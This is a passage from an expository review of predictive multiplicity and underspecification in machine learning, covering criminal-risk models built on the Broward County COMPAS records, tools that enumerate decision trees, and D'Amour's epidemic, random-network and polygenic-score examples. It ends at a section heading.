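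The argument requires the Rashomon set to be large in this sense, which Rudin expects when the outcomes are noisy, and the simple models to be flexible enough to approximate the others. Breiman's results partly fit this. On the diabetes data, where he suspected that bagging was already close to the lowest attainable error, the forest's error was only 1.1 points lower than a single tree's. For recognising distorted capital letters, each of which has one right answer, the forest reduced the error from 12.4% to 3.4%. The glass data fits less well, since the error was high but the forest still improved on the tree by 8.4 points.

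Rudin's answer to such cases is that CART, the program that built Breiman's single trees, can miss a better tree, as ID3 can. Breiman and three colleagues had published CART in 1984. He gave trees in general a B, but the grade applied only to the trees CART could find. Newer programs search directly for the best small tree, which Rudin concedes was impractical on the computers of Breiman's time.

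She also counts more kinds of model as simple. A linear model has to change the predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age. A generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each variable, can let the risk fall with age and then level off. Hoadley's scorecards were of this type, and one slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception. Rudin thinks such results are normal for tables of noisy data, and cites her own work on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. Complex methods did no better there than logistic regression, which also let the power company's engineers understand the model and help correct the data.

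If Rudin is right, people who work with noisy tables can often use a readable model without losing accuracy. They still can't assume its explanation is right, because the Rashomon set may contain thousands of readable models. Instead of relying on a single model, one method from Rudin's group finds many good models on many resamples of the data and reports the range of each variable's importance across them.

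### D'Amour on deep learning

Rudin allows for complex networks in tasks such as image recognition, where she expects the Rashomon effect to be weaker. D'Amour's *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) reports that the effect grew stronger in these tasks as models became more accurate. The gains in vision and language came from networks with more adjustable weights than the data could determine, and these networks often solve the task in unexpected ways. Some image classifiers rely on features that people can't see or would consider secondary.

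D'Amour and 39 colleagues trained sets of networks that usually differed only in the random seed. The networks had nearly the same held-out accuracy but varied much more on stress tests. D'Amour realised only after the project ended that Breiman's 100 training runs were a small version of the same experiment. Breiman had also changed only the starting weights, but he had no stress tests to show whether the differences mattered in use.

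D'Amour agrees that averaging makes predictions more stable and often more accurate, but doubts that it solves the underlying problem. If several contradictory accounts of cause and effect fit the same data, their average is rarely the true one. Suppose an ensemble trained at the first clinic contains three copies of the cough rule and two of the fever rule. Its vote is right for every patient there. At the second clinic, where only fever matters, the cough rules outvote the fever rules whenever they disagree. The ensemble is right for 70% of patients there, while the fever rules alone would be right for all of them.

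The team's experiments showed a milder version of this result. Averaging sometimes improved performance on the stress tests, but where the networks varied a lot, the average could do worse than the best single network. D'Amour recommends specifying more exactly what a model must do, using knowledge of the field to exclude some candidates, and designing data collection better.

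## Criminal-risk models that disagree about individuals (2018 to 2026)

Breiman showed that models with nearly equal accuracy can look very different, but he didn't count how many cases they would predict differently. That number matters more when each case is a person whom a court may detain or release. Since 2018 several research groups have developed ways to measure these differences, often testing them on the same criminal records from Broward County, Florida.

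### The Broward County records

Courts in the United States use risk scores to inform decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. One such score comes from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial program whose formula is secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records of Broward County defendants that included their COMPAS scores, criminal histories and whether police arrested them again. Research groups have cleaned these records in different ways, keeping between about 3,400 and 6,900 cases, so their results are not exactly comparable.

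Models fitted to the records predict rearrest correctly about two-thirds of the time. The best linear classifier that Marx and colleagues found was wrong on 32.7% of the training cases and 33.4% of the held-out cases. They had balanced the data so that a coin toss would be wrong half the time. For rearrest for a violent crime, the held-out error was 37.9%. Two models that are each wrong about a third of the time could in principle disagree on two-thirds of the defendants.

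The records also show only arrests, so a model's accuracy here means how well it predicts arrests. No choice of model can correct this flaw in the records. Fisher and colleagues point out that arrest rates may not reflect how much crime different groups commit.

### What a good imitation of COMPAS could rely on

Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how much COMPAS relied on race and sex. COMPAS doesn't use race directly, but other information can stand in for it. Because the formula was secret, they fitted their own models to predict each defendant's COMPAS score for violent reoffending. Their models therefore imitate COMPAS rather than predict who will reoffend.

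A single imitation would prove little, because another one could match the scores equally well while relying on different variables. Fisher and colleagues therefore studied all the good imitations together. They began with Breiman's shuffling technique, which makes a variable useless to the model. The model reliance of a model f is

MR(f) = loss of f with the variable shuffled / loss of f on the original data

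A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the variable at all, and a value of 2 means that its loss doubles without it. Model class reliance is the range of these values across the Rashomon set:

MCR = [ smallest MR(f), largest MR(f) ] over all f in the Rashomon set

Suppose every near-best model has an error rate of 30%. Shuffling age raises the error to 33% for the model that relies on age least and to 45% for the model that relies on it most. Dividing these by the original 30% gives a range of 1.1 to 1.5. If the lower end were well above 1, no good model could do without age, and if the upper end were close to 1, no good model would rely on it much. In Breiman's hepatitis data, either of two correlated variables could replace the other, so the lower end would probably be near 1 for both variables and the upper end well above 1.

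Fisher and colleagues used data on 3,373 African-American and white defendants. They used 500 of them to choose a flexible class of models and a reference model, and the other 2,873 to measure how much the models relied on particular variables. They included models whose squared error was up to about 10% larger than the reference model's. To measure reliance, they shuffled race and sex together, and then shuffled age, the number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony.

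| Variables shuffled | Reference model | Range over near-best models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Among models that imitate the COMPAS score almost as well as the best one, losing the information in race and sex raises the error by at most 56%, while losing that in the other three variables raises it by at least 77%. The two ranges don't overlap, although their 95% intervals do slightly. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play between no role and a modest role in the COMPAS score, and that the other variables matter more.

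The conclusion assumes that at least one of the near-best imitations relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check. It also depends on which variables count as legitimate. Police arrest some groups disproportionately for minor offences, so a record of prior misdemeanours can act as a proxy for race. Shuffling race leaves that proxy in place. A score could therefore rely little on race by this measure and still treat two racial groups very differently.

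### Counting the people affected

Model class reliance describes which variables models use, but two models can use different variables and still make the same prediction for each person. Marx and colleagues measured disagreement directly by comparing a baseline model, the one a developer would normally deploy, with every other model whose error is within the margin.

Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one near-best model contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if the developer replaced the baseline with one near-best model. The next table has ten imaginary defendants and three models, with A as the baseline. "Yes" means the defendant was rearrested or was predicted to be.

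| Person | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Does B or C contradict A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no | neither |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | both |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | B |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | neither |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | neither |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | no | C |
| 7 | no | no | no | yes | C |
| 8 | no | no | no | yes | C |
| 9 | no | no | no | no | neither |
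| 10 | no | no | no | no | neither |

Each model makes three mistakes, so all three are 70% accurate. B's predictions differ from A's for persons 2 and 3, and C's differ from A's for persons 2, 6, 7 and 8. In total, five people would get a different prediction from B or C than from A, so the ambiguity is 5/10, or 50%. Switching from A to B changes two predictions and switching to C changes four, so the discrepancy is 4/10, or 40%. Ambiguity can't be smaller than discrepancy, because it counts everyone affected by at least one switch. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, since all three models are wrong about person 1.

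Real data allow too many linear classifiers to compare one by one, so Marx and colleagues use an optimisation program. To compute ambiguity for a group of people, the program finds the most accurate linear classifier that contradicts the baseline on each person. If that classifier's error is within the margin, the person counts towards ambiguity. To compute discrepancy, the program finds the near-best classifier that disagrees with the baseline on the most people.

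On the rearrest data, with a margin of one percentage point, 44% of people had a prediction that depended on which near-best model the developer picked (ambiguity), but switching to another near-best model would change at most 17% of predictions (discrepancy). Across eight sets of criminal records, including the two from Broward County, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

Such conflicts arise because the models weight the same features differently. The baseline gives 16.6 points for five or more prior offences but only 0.5 for being 25 or younger. The near-best model that disagrees with it most gives 7.8 points for the prior offences and 7.7 for being 25 or younger. The two models therefore score a young defendant with a short record quite differently, although their held-out error rates are similar, at 33.4% and 34.5%.

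That gap of 1.1 points is too small to show which model is better. The two models disagreed on about 162 of the 1,076 held-out cases (15.1%), and the baseline was right on about 12 more cases than the other model. Two equally good models that disagreed on that many cases would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time.

A check that required less computation gave much lower figures. Marx and colleagues also fitted 1,100 models with a standard statistical package, varying only the settings that limit the size of the weights. Among the near-best of these, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy was 7%. A developer who trains and compares a batch of models can therefore find a conflict but can't rule one out.

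A yes-or-no prediction may also change because the estimated risk moved only slightly, such as from 49% to 51%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore counts only changes in the risk estimate above a chosen size. With a threshold of 20 percentage points and a margin of 1%, discrepancy on the Broward rearrest data was 5.4%. The models and the measure of error are different, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 17%, but it suggests that many of the people affected are close to the cut-off. For the others, the choice of model can change a moderate risk estimate into a high one.

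### Listing every near-best tree

An optimisation program has to run again for each new question about the Rashomon set. With a complete list of near-best models, researchers could answer any question by searching the list. Murphy and Pazzani made such lists in 1994 for problems with five features. In 2022, Xin and colleagues made the first complete lists for real data with TreeFARMS, a program that finds every near-best decision tree up to a given depth.

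TreeFARMS uses branch and bound, which discards large groups of trees without building them. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants, and a tree's score is its number of errors plus 10 for each leaf, so lower scores are better. If the best tree has five leaves and 300 errors, its score is 350. With a margin of 10%, the program must list every tree with a score of at most 385.

The program builds trees from the top. An unfinished tree might have four leaves, two of them final and two that further questions could divide. If the final leaves already contain 350 errors, the score can't be lower than 350 + 40 = 390, even if the rest of the tree makes no errors. Every tree that begins this way is over the limit, so the program drops them all. If the final leaves contain 300 errors, the lowest possible score is 340, and the search continues.

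Assuming the rest of the tree will be perfect often underestimates its errors. If ten defendants have identical records and six of them were rearrested, any tree must make the same prediction for all ten and will be wrong about at least four. TreeFARMS counts these unavoidable errors when it calculates the lowest score a tree could reach, which lets it discard more trees. It also saves memory by storing each subtree only once. If 1,000 left branches can each be paired with any of 1,000 right branches, storing those 2,000 branches represents a million trees.

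On the Broward records, TreeFARMS took about three seconds with a margin of 10% and a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the same penalty as in the example. Widening the margin to 15% and halving the penalty produced the 10¹² trees mentioned earlier. When the set is far too large to store, the program can draw a random sample from it.

Xin and colleagues also tested whether older methods, run many times on different samples of the data, could find the same trees. Most of the trees they produced were outside the Rashomon set, and many were duplicates. On Monk2, a small artificial problem, one method found 488 distinct trees in 46 seconds, while TreeFARMS found about 100 million. Comparing a few runs, as Kwok and Carter and later Breiman did, can therefore miss nearly all the near-best trees.

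With TreeFARMS, the user must choose the margin before the search and can't sort the trees until it ends. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, point out that people rarely know the right margin in advance. The program may produce billions of trees if the margin is too wide and hardly any if it's too narrow. Their program, SORTeD, lists trees from best to worst, so the user can ask for the best thousand or stop at any time.

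SORTeD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a question. Suppose the two best subtrees on the left score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best on the right score 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination scores 0.20. The next candidates score 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 and 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, so the program returns the 0.42 tree next and saves the other for later. It computes further subtrees only as needed. In tests on 30 data sets, with lists of up to a million trees, SORTeD usually finished in under 10 seconds and was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

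A short list of the best trees is enough for some purposes. Arslan and colleagues ranked variables by how much worse the best trees became without each one. The five most important variables from the top 100 trees closely matched those from the top 10,000 in 26 of 29 data sets. The five from the single best tree matched as closely in 19.

Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, gained more speed by giving up the guarantee of a complete list. Their program, PRAXIS, quickly builds a reasonably good completion of each unfinished tree, instead of scoring the unfinished part as if it were perfect, and drops the tree if the result is over the limit. In the example, the unfinished tree with a lowest possible score of 340 might get a quick completion with 60 more errors, for a score of 400, and PRAXIS would drop it. A better completion with two extra leaves and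 20 more errors would score 380, so the program would miss a tree that belongs on the list. To reduce such losses, PRAXIS relaxes its limit for one side of a question whenever it finds a better subtree for the other.

Heile and colleagues ran all three programs on 4,966 Broward records with 44 yes/no features, using a 3% margin and allowing at most five questions on any path.

| Program | Time | Peak memory |
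|---|---|---|
| TreeFARMS (2022) | 65.08 seconds | 3,742 MB |
| SORTeD (2025) | 7.23 seconds | 164 MB |
| PRAXIS (2026) | 0.09 seconds | 130 MB |

PRAXIS found every near-best tree in five resamples of these records. On the 22 data sets with a complete list for comparison, it found at least 98% of such trees on average. The speed difference matters more with larger data. On 5,000 customer records with 472 features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTeD took about 34 hours. PRAXIS also handled 11 million particle physics records in 40 minutes, while none of the other programs finished within 90 hours and 200 GB of memory.

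### Multiplicity as a harm

When a court uses a model to class a defendant as high risk, the defendant can reasonably ask why it chose that model. If an equally accurate model would have classed the defendant as low risk, the court can't justify its choice of model by accuracy. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of arbitrariness in machine learning, uses a definition of the Rashomon effect that includes "the absence of evidence to elevate one above others". A developer who deploys whichever model the software returns has made a choice that affects people without a reason for it, and may not know there was a choice.

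Marx and colleagues argue that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. They want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy as routinely as the error rate. They also warn against explanations that make a prediction sound inevitable. With an ambiguity of 44%, a developer could produce contradictory explanations for 44% of the predictions, each faithful to some near-best model.

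Conflicting predictions can affect some racial and ethnic groups more than others. When Marx and colleagues predicted violent rearrest, near-best models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white defendants. But for rearrest in general, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* reported an ambiguity of 39% for African-Americans, 49% for white defendants and 98% for Hispanic defendants. The group most affected by the choice of model thus varies with the outcome, the kind of model and the measure of conflict.

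Marx and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, giving the favourable prediction to anyone on whom the models conflict. In the table of ten people, this means predicting "no" for persons 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. There are still three mistakes, but all are now predictions of "no" for people who were rearrested, whereas model A missed two such people and wrongly flagged one other person. The models' equal accuracy doesn't settle whether this trade is worthwhile. A court might accept it if its main worry is detaining people needlessly, but not if its main worry is new offences.

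### Multiplicity as an opportunity

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, see the same facts as mostly good news. If thousands of models are about equally accurate, a developer can choose one that, for example, is short enough to read, treats groups more equally or never lowers the predicted risk because someone has more prior offences. With a list of near-best models, the developer can search for one that meets a new requirement instead of having to formulate and solve a new optimisation problem, as is normally the case.

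Experts rarely accept the first readable model they see, because they can see what is wrong with it but may not be able to state all their requirements in advance. Researchers call this difficulty the "interaction bottleneck". The interactive display TimberTrek lets experts browse a list of models instead. Its developers demonstrated it with the 1,365 best small decision trees for the Broward records.

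Rudin and colleagues use credit records to support the claim about simple models. The scoring company FICO released the records for a 2018 competition, whose organisers had thought that no readable model could be accurate on them. Seven methods, including boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network, had average accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, and a readable model had the highest. A single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. The models also relied on different variables. Shuffling the values for the share of available credit in use raised logistic regression's loss by 23% but had no effect on the most accurate model.

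They expect the same for reoffending, because whether someone is arrested months or years later depends partly on chance. They therefore want courts to use readable models by default, and they reject the claim that accuracy requires secrecy. They also propose using the Rashomon set to check a developer's claim that no fairer model is equally accurate. Finding one in the set would refute the claim, but failing to find one would be weaker evidence for it, because the programs search only one kind of model.

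In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) list only the near-best trees that suit a particular use. In a falling tree, the leaves with the highest risk come earliest, so a doctor can identify the most urgent patients after one or two questions. They cite research showing that Rashomon sets also contain models that do well on robustness and privacy.

### What the margin decides

Marx and colleagues accept that a developer may choose among near-best models by a second criterion, as long as it is a genuine goal and not a convenient way to break ties. They object that the second criterion may not single out one model. When they looked for near-best models with the smallest difference in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, 102 models came within 1% of the best on this criterion too. The developer would still have to choose one, and the people on whom those models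 disagreed could still complain that the choice was arbitrary.

Rudin and colleagues accept that predictions conflict. They regard the amount of conflict as useful information about how uncertain a prediction is, which a developer who trains only one model never sees. They also argue that looking at a single model can make predictions seem unfair when they aren't. Cooper and others reported in 2024 that when they averaged models over many resamples of the data sets commonly used to study unfairness, the resulting model was already fair. Some earlier researchers may therefore have been correcting a bias specific to the one model they trained.

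The amount of harm or opportunity depends on the margin. In the table of ten people, a fourth model that copied A but predicted "yes" for person 9 would make four mistakes, one more than A. A margin of zero would exclude this model, but a margin of 10 percentage points would admit it and raise the ambiguity from 50% to 60%. If the class of models is flexible enough to change one answer at a time, the wider margin brings ambiguity to 100%, because changing any one of A's answers adds at most one mistake. Marx and colleagues had about 4,300 training cases, so for such a class a margin of 0.02 percentage points would make nearly everyone's prediction ambiguous. Their figure of 44% is lower because a linear classifier usually can't change its answer for one person without changing it for others.

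A wider margin also gives more opportunity to choose a fairer tree, but that tree may be less accurate. If the best tree has a score of 0.35, a relative margin of 15% admits trees that score about 0.05 worse, which could mean five more wrong predictions per 100 people. To show this trade-off, Arslan and colleagues took the ten million most accurate trees, measured how much better each one identified true positives in one group than in another, and plotted the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness. A court could use such a plot to decide how much accuracy to give up, without fixing a margin first.

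Marx and colleagues propose setting the margin wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in use, given the uncertainty in the measured error rates. By that standard, one percentage point is not a wide margin for the Broward data, where a single model's held-out error is uncertain by almost three points either way. Their rule works only if future defendants resemble past ones, and deep networks with nearly equal held-out accuracy have since turned out to differ much more when the cases change.

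The number of models in the set is a poor guide to harm or opportunity, since most of the near-best trees that McTavish and colleagues counted in the Broward records were duplicates. Ambiguity and discrepancy avoid this problem because they count people, so extra trees that match existing ones in every prediction add nothing to either measure.

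## An epidemic, a random network and a genetic score (2020)

Marx and colleagues compared models on defendants from the records used to build them. D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020), a team led from Google, studied how near-equal models behave on cases of a different kind. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out cases from the training source.

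Underspecification is a property of the whole pipeline, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) define in the journal version of the paper as everything a developer does to train and validate a model. The models a pipeline could return make up a set, written F*, that is close to a Rashomon set, but the two can differ. Suppose the first clinic borrows some patients with only one symptom and rejects any rule that fails on them. The fever and cough rules still fit the clinic's own records equally well, so the Rashomon set for those records is unchanged. But the cough rule fails on the borrowed patients, so the pipeline can no longer return it.

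*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary for a wider audience, describes underspecification as the gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. If a pipeline checks only held-out accuracy, whether the model meets the other requirements may depend on the random seed, the order of the data or even the hardware.

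The 2020 paper cites earlier work on multiplicity by Fisher, Semenova, Marx and Andrew Ross, each with colleagues. It does not cite Breiman, although Semenova and colleagues use his term in their title.

### Structural and underspecified failures

Researchers already knew that accurate models often fail in new settings. The usual explanation was that relying on the wrong pattern improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In one of their examples, a classifier is trained to detect skin cancer in hospital photographs. Doctors often draw ink marks around suspicious moles, so the ink helps to predict cancer. A classifier that uses the ink will score higher on held-out photographs than one that ignores it, but will do badly on photographs without ink. Selecting for held-out accuracy tends to favor models that use the ink, so all the good models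 should fail in the same way.

In an underspecified failure, a sound model was available and scored just as well, but nothing in the procedure favoured it. The fever and cough rules at the first clinic are an example. The failure becomes structural if the clinic's thermometer gives the wrong reading for 5% of patients. The fever rule's accuracy then falls to 95%, while the cough rule's stays at 100%. Held-out accuracy now favours the wrong rule, and more training runs or more patients would only confirm the choice.

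To correct a structural failure, the developer has to change the data or accept a lower held-out score. An underspecified pipeline instead needs an extra requirement, which should reduce held-out accuracy little, if at all, because some of the models with nearly equal scores already meet it.

To tell the failures apart, a developer can train many models and test them all on the new cases. If some fail and others don't, the pipeline is underspecified. If they all fail alike, a structural failure is likely but not certain, because the runs may not have varied anything that affects which model is chosen. For example, a program that breaks ties by column order would return the cough rule every time if the cough column came first, even though the fever rule fits equally well.

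### Two epidemics with the same beginning

The paper's simplest example has only two adjustable numbers. Epidemiologists often divide a population into people who are susceptible to a disease, people who are infected and people who have recovered. In this SIR model, β is the number of people each infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and D is the average number of days an infection lasts. If S and I are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, then

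new infections per day = β × S × I

recoveries per day = I / D

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

growth rate = β − 1/D

Early counts of infected people therefore determine this difference but not β or D separately. With β = 0.2 and D = 10, the rate is 0.2 − 1/10 = 0.1. With β = 0.6 and D = 2, it is 0.6 − 1/2 = 0.1. The number of infected people doubles about every seven days in both epidemics.

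The two epidemics peak at very different heights. The peak depends on R₀ = β × D, the number of people one infected person infects in a fully susceptible population. Infections stop rising when each infected person infects only one other, which happens when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R₀. A derivation by Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*, implies that the share who have recovered by then is (ln R₀)/R₀. Everyone else is infected:

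peak share infected = 1 − (1 + ln R₀) / R₀

| | Long infection | Short infection |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| D | 10 days | 2 days |
| Early growth rate per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| R₀ | 2 | 1.2 |
| Infected on day 60, starting from one person | about 400 | about 400 |
| Susceptible at the peak | 50% | 83% |
| Recovered at the peak | 35% | 15% |
| Infected at the peak | 15% | 1.5% |

In a city of a million people, about 153,000 would be ill at once in one epidemic and about 15,000 in the other.

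A fitting program returns one pair of values without showing that other pairs also fit. D'Amour and colleagues found that the pair depended on the program's starting value of D. A common method adjusts β and D together in small steps, in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A small change in D changes the growth rate 1/D² times as much as the same change in β, so when D is large the program adjusts β and barely changes D.

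For example, suppose the program starts with β = 0.3 and D = 10. The growth rate is then 0.2, which is too high, so the program lowers β to about 0.2 and leaves D near 10. If it starts with β = 0.3 and D = 2, the growth rate is too low, and the program stops at about β = 0.58 and D = 2.07. Both results fit the early counts, but the first predicts a peak of 15% and the second a peak of 1.6%, only because the initial guess for D was different.

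### What epidemiologists already knew

Epidemiologists call this an identifiability problem, and they had described it before 2020. In *Post-death Transmission of Ebola*, Weitz and Dushoff (2014) showed that models with infections lasting 14, 28 or 42 days fit the same early growth equally well, with an R₀ of 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5 respectively. For a given delay before burial, models also fit early case counts equally well whether none or all of the transmission came from the bodies of the dead. Safer burials would make no difference in the first case and would stop the epidemic in the second. Contact tracing narrowed the share of transmission after death to between 10% and 30%.

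Perfect counts would be enough to tell the two infections apart, because the short one uses up susceptible people faster and so its growth slows slightly sooner. In the city of a million, the SIR model gives about 403 infected people on day 60 for the long infection and 398 for the short one, a difference too small for a health department to detect if it missed a few cases.

R₀ may remain uncertain even with much more data. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (2021), Melikechi, Young and colleagues simulated an epidemic with an R₀ of 3 in a population of ten million, added noise to the daily counts, and repeated this 1,000 times. Their estimates of R₀ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data continued until more than half the population had been infected. The estimates lay close to a line along which β − 1/D is constant. The paper also gives an approximate proof that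 changes along this line are the hardest to detect before the peak. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) likewise finds that the growth rate becomes clear quickly, while β remains uncertain even after infections begin to level off.

England had a similar problem in December 2021, when the Omicron variant of the coronavirus arrived. It was clear from early data that Omicron was spreading faster than the previous variant, but not how severe it was or how the public would respond. A University of Warwick model projected peaks ranging from 1,500 hospital admissions a day, if controls were strict and Omicron was one-fifth as severe as the previous variant, to 25,000, if controls were limited and it was equally severe. Keeling and Dyson write that the difficulty was choosing among many plausible projections, some of which matched the later peak while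 others greatly exceeded it. The modellers gave the government's advisers several scenarios, whereas an automatic pipeline would have returned one.

The epidemic example therefore shows that a pipeline can be underspecified without a large network or complicated data. It assumes that the analyst uses only early counts of infected people. Anyone who also counted recoveries could immediately tell the two epidemics in the table apart, because a tenth of the infected people recover each day in one and half in the other. Epidemiologists look for such information, often by following infections within households, but it takes longer to collect.

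### Two random networks

More early counts would help with the epidemic because one pair of values is true. The second example concerns networks that are all slightly wrong. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified neural network mathematically:

f(x) = τ · σ(Wx)

Here x is a list of input numbers. The network multiplies x by a table of weights W, applies a fixed function σ to each result, and adds up the results using a second list of weights τ. W is random and never changes, so training fits only τ, whereas in an ordinary network it would adjust both. Drawing a new W is therefore like changing the random seed. The right answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, β₀ · x, where β₀ is a list of weights unrelated to the β in the epidemic model.

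Two large networks with different random weights have almost the same average squared error, R. To find out whether they make the same mistakes, the team compared their answers. If e₁ and e₂ are the two networks' errors on one case, the difference between their answers is e₁ − e₂, and

average of (e₁ − e₂)² = 2R − 2 × average of (e₁ × e₂)

This would be zero if the networks made identical errors, and 2R if their errors were unrelated, because the last term would then be zero. The team found values close to 2R, so knowing where one network goes wrong gives almost no information about where the other does. If R is small, both networks still give nearly the right answer, so their answers are also close to each other.

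The two networks can respond very differently to a shift in the inputs. When the team added the same small list of numbers, x₀, to every input, one network's error could triple while the other's stayed almost unchanged.

For a much smaller example of the same effect, suppose the right answer is the first input, x₁. Network A returns x₁ + 0.1x₂, and network B returns x₁ + 0.1x₃, where x₂ and x₃ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

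| Average squared error | Network A | Network B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| After adding 1.4 to every x₂ | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The right answer doesn't change, because it depends only on x₁. The shift of 1.4 looks large next to x₂ alone, but it would be small if each case had 300 inputs of this size, because the whole list would then have a length of about 17. Averaging also helps here, because A and B are wrong in unrelated ways. It didn't help at the clinic, where the cough rules outvoted the fever rules.

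The shift is adversarial because designing it requires knowing network A's weights. The team used those weights to choose the x₀ that pushes A's answers as far off as possible, while keeping x₀ at right angles to β₀ so that the correct answers stayed the same. Network B has different random weights, so x₀ has no special effect on it. Someone who knew B's weights could design another shift that throws off B's answers but not A's.

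This proof shows that two networks with equal error can respond differently to a shift, even a small one that leaves every right answer the same. It doesn't show how often such shifts occur. When a hospital buys a new scanner, its images change in a way that doesn't depend on either network's weights, and the change might harm both networks or neither. Drawing W again wouldn't solve the problem, because both networks have hidden weaknesses and a new draw would only produce a different one.

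### A thousand scores for eye pressure

The third example uses data from real people and a shift that nobody designed to make a model fail. A polygenic score predicts a trait, such as height or the risk of a disease, by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Most of the large studies behind these scores recruited people of European ancestry, and the scores usually predict less accurately for people of other ancestries.

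D'Amour and colleagues predicted eye pressure, which matters for glaucoma, using data from UK Biobank, a large collection of volunteers' health records and DNA. They had 4,054 relevant genetic variants. Many were almost interchangeable because people inherit DNA in long stretches, so someone with one variant usually has its neighbours too. This correlation, called linkage disequilibrium, makes it hard to tell which variant affects the trait and which ones just accompany it.

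The usual solution is to group correlated variants into clusters and use one from each. The team formed 129 clusters and compiled 1,000 different sets of one variant per cluster, including a set chosen by a standard program. If the clusters were equally large, there would be about 10¹⁹³ possible sets. The team fitted a score for each of the 1,000 sets on 82,309 British participants, then tested it on 9,662 other British participants and on 14,898 whom they classed as "non-British".

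The scores performed about equally well on the British test group but varied much more on the other group. The other group was larger, so a noisier test probably doesn't explain the wider spread. The score chosen by the standard program did slightly better than most for British participants, but no better than the rest for the other group.

The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135, with a 95% interval from 0.070 to 0.20. A value of 1 would mean the 1,000 scores ranked in the same order in both groups, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated. If performance follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.135 means the better of two scores on British participants is also the better one on the second group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

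British test results are still useful despite the low correlation. A score that failed completely on the British group would probably fail on the second group too. But the team had chosen scores that performed almost equally well on British participants, which left little real difference to rank. The result therefore applies to the choice a developer faces after discarding the bad scores.

### Why correlated variants travel badly

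Suppose a variant that raises eye pressure has a neighbour with no effect of its own. If the correlation between them is 0.95, the neighbour can account for 0.95², or about 90%, of the variation that the real cause explains. In a population with a different history, the two may have separated more often. If their correlation is 0.5 there, the neighbour accounts for 25%. The two variants are hard to tell apart in the British data, just as fever and cough could not be told apart in the first clinic's records.

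Later research supports this explanation, most strongly for people of African ancestry. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (2025) examined scores for 52 traits, built from data on people of European ancestry. Their predictive power fell to 24% of the European level for people of African ancestry, 37% for East Asian ancestry and 51% for South Asian ancestry. Differences in linkage and in how common the variants are explained 82% of the loss for African ancestry, but only 34% for East Asian and 25% for South Asian ancestry.

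Part of this loss is closer to a structural failure. A variant that affects eye pressure explains little of the variation in the new population if it is rare there, even when a score identifies it correctly. *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* (2026) treats both mechanisms as causes of the decline. The evidence for underspecification is the spread among the 1,000 scores, not a fall in accuracy that they all share.

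Groups also differ in ways other than linkage. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* (2026) reports that a person's genetic distance from the original sample only weakly predicts the score's accuracy for that person, and that measures of socioeconomic position predict it about as well. The participants the team classed as "non-British" may have differed from the others in many such ways, and the experiment doesn't separate these differences.

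Calling the result underspecified also assumes that a sound score was available. *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* (2025) gives some support for this. It tested scores built from 343,047 white British participants on people with ancestry from seven regions, including India, China and West Africa, and found that the variants that cause a trait have similar effects across ancestries. A score made of those variants could therefore, in principle, work for many populations. But if the variants that cause high eye pressure were not among the 4,054, none of the 1,000 scores was fully sound, and the best of them only used neighbouring variants that happened to stay associated with the causal ones.

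The team deliberately made these scores differ by changing which variants each one used. A developer who used only the standard program would get the same variants every time and might never discover the alternatives.

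## Identically trained deep networks under stress tests (2020)

Training a deep network twice with the same program and data usually gives two different networks, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Developers normally keep one and assume any other would have done as well, because held-out accuracy hardly changes from run to run. The main experiments in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* tested this assumption on image classifiers, two medical imaging systems, a language model and a program that predicts kidney injury.

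### The retraining protocol

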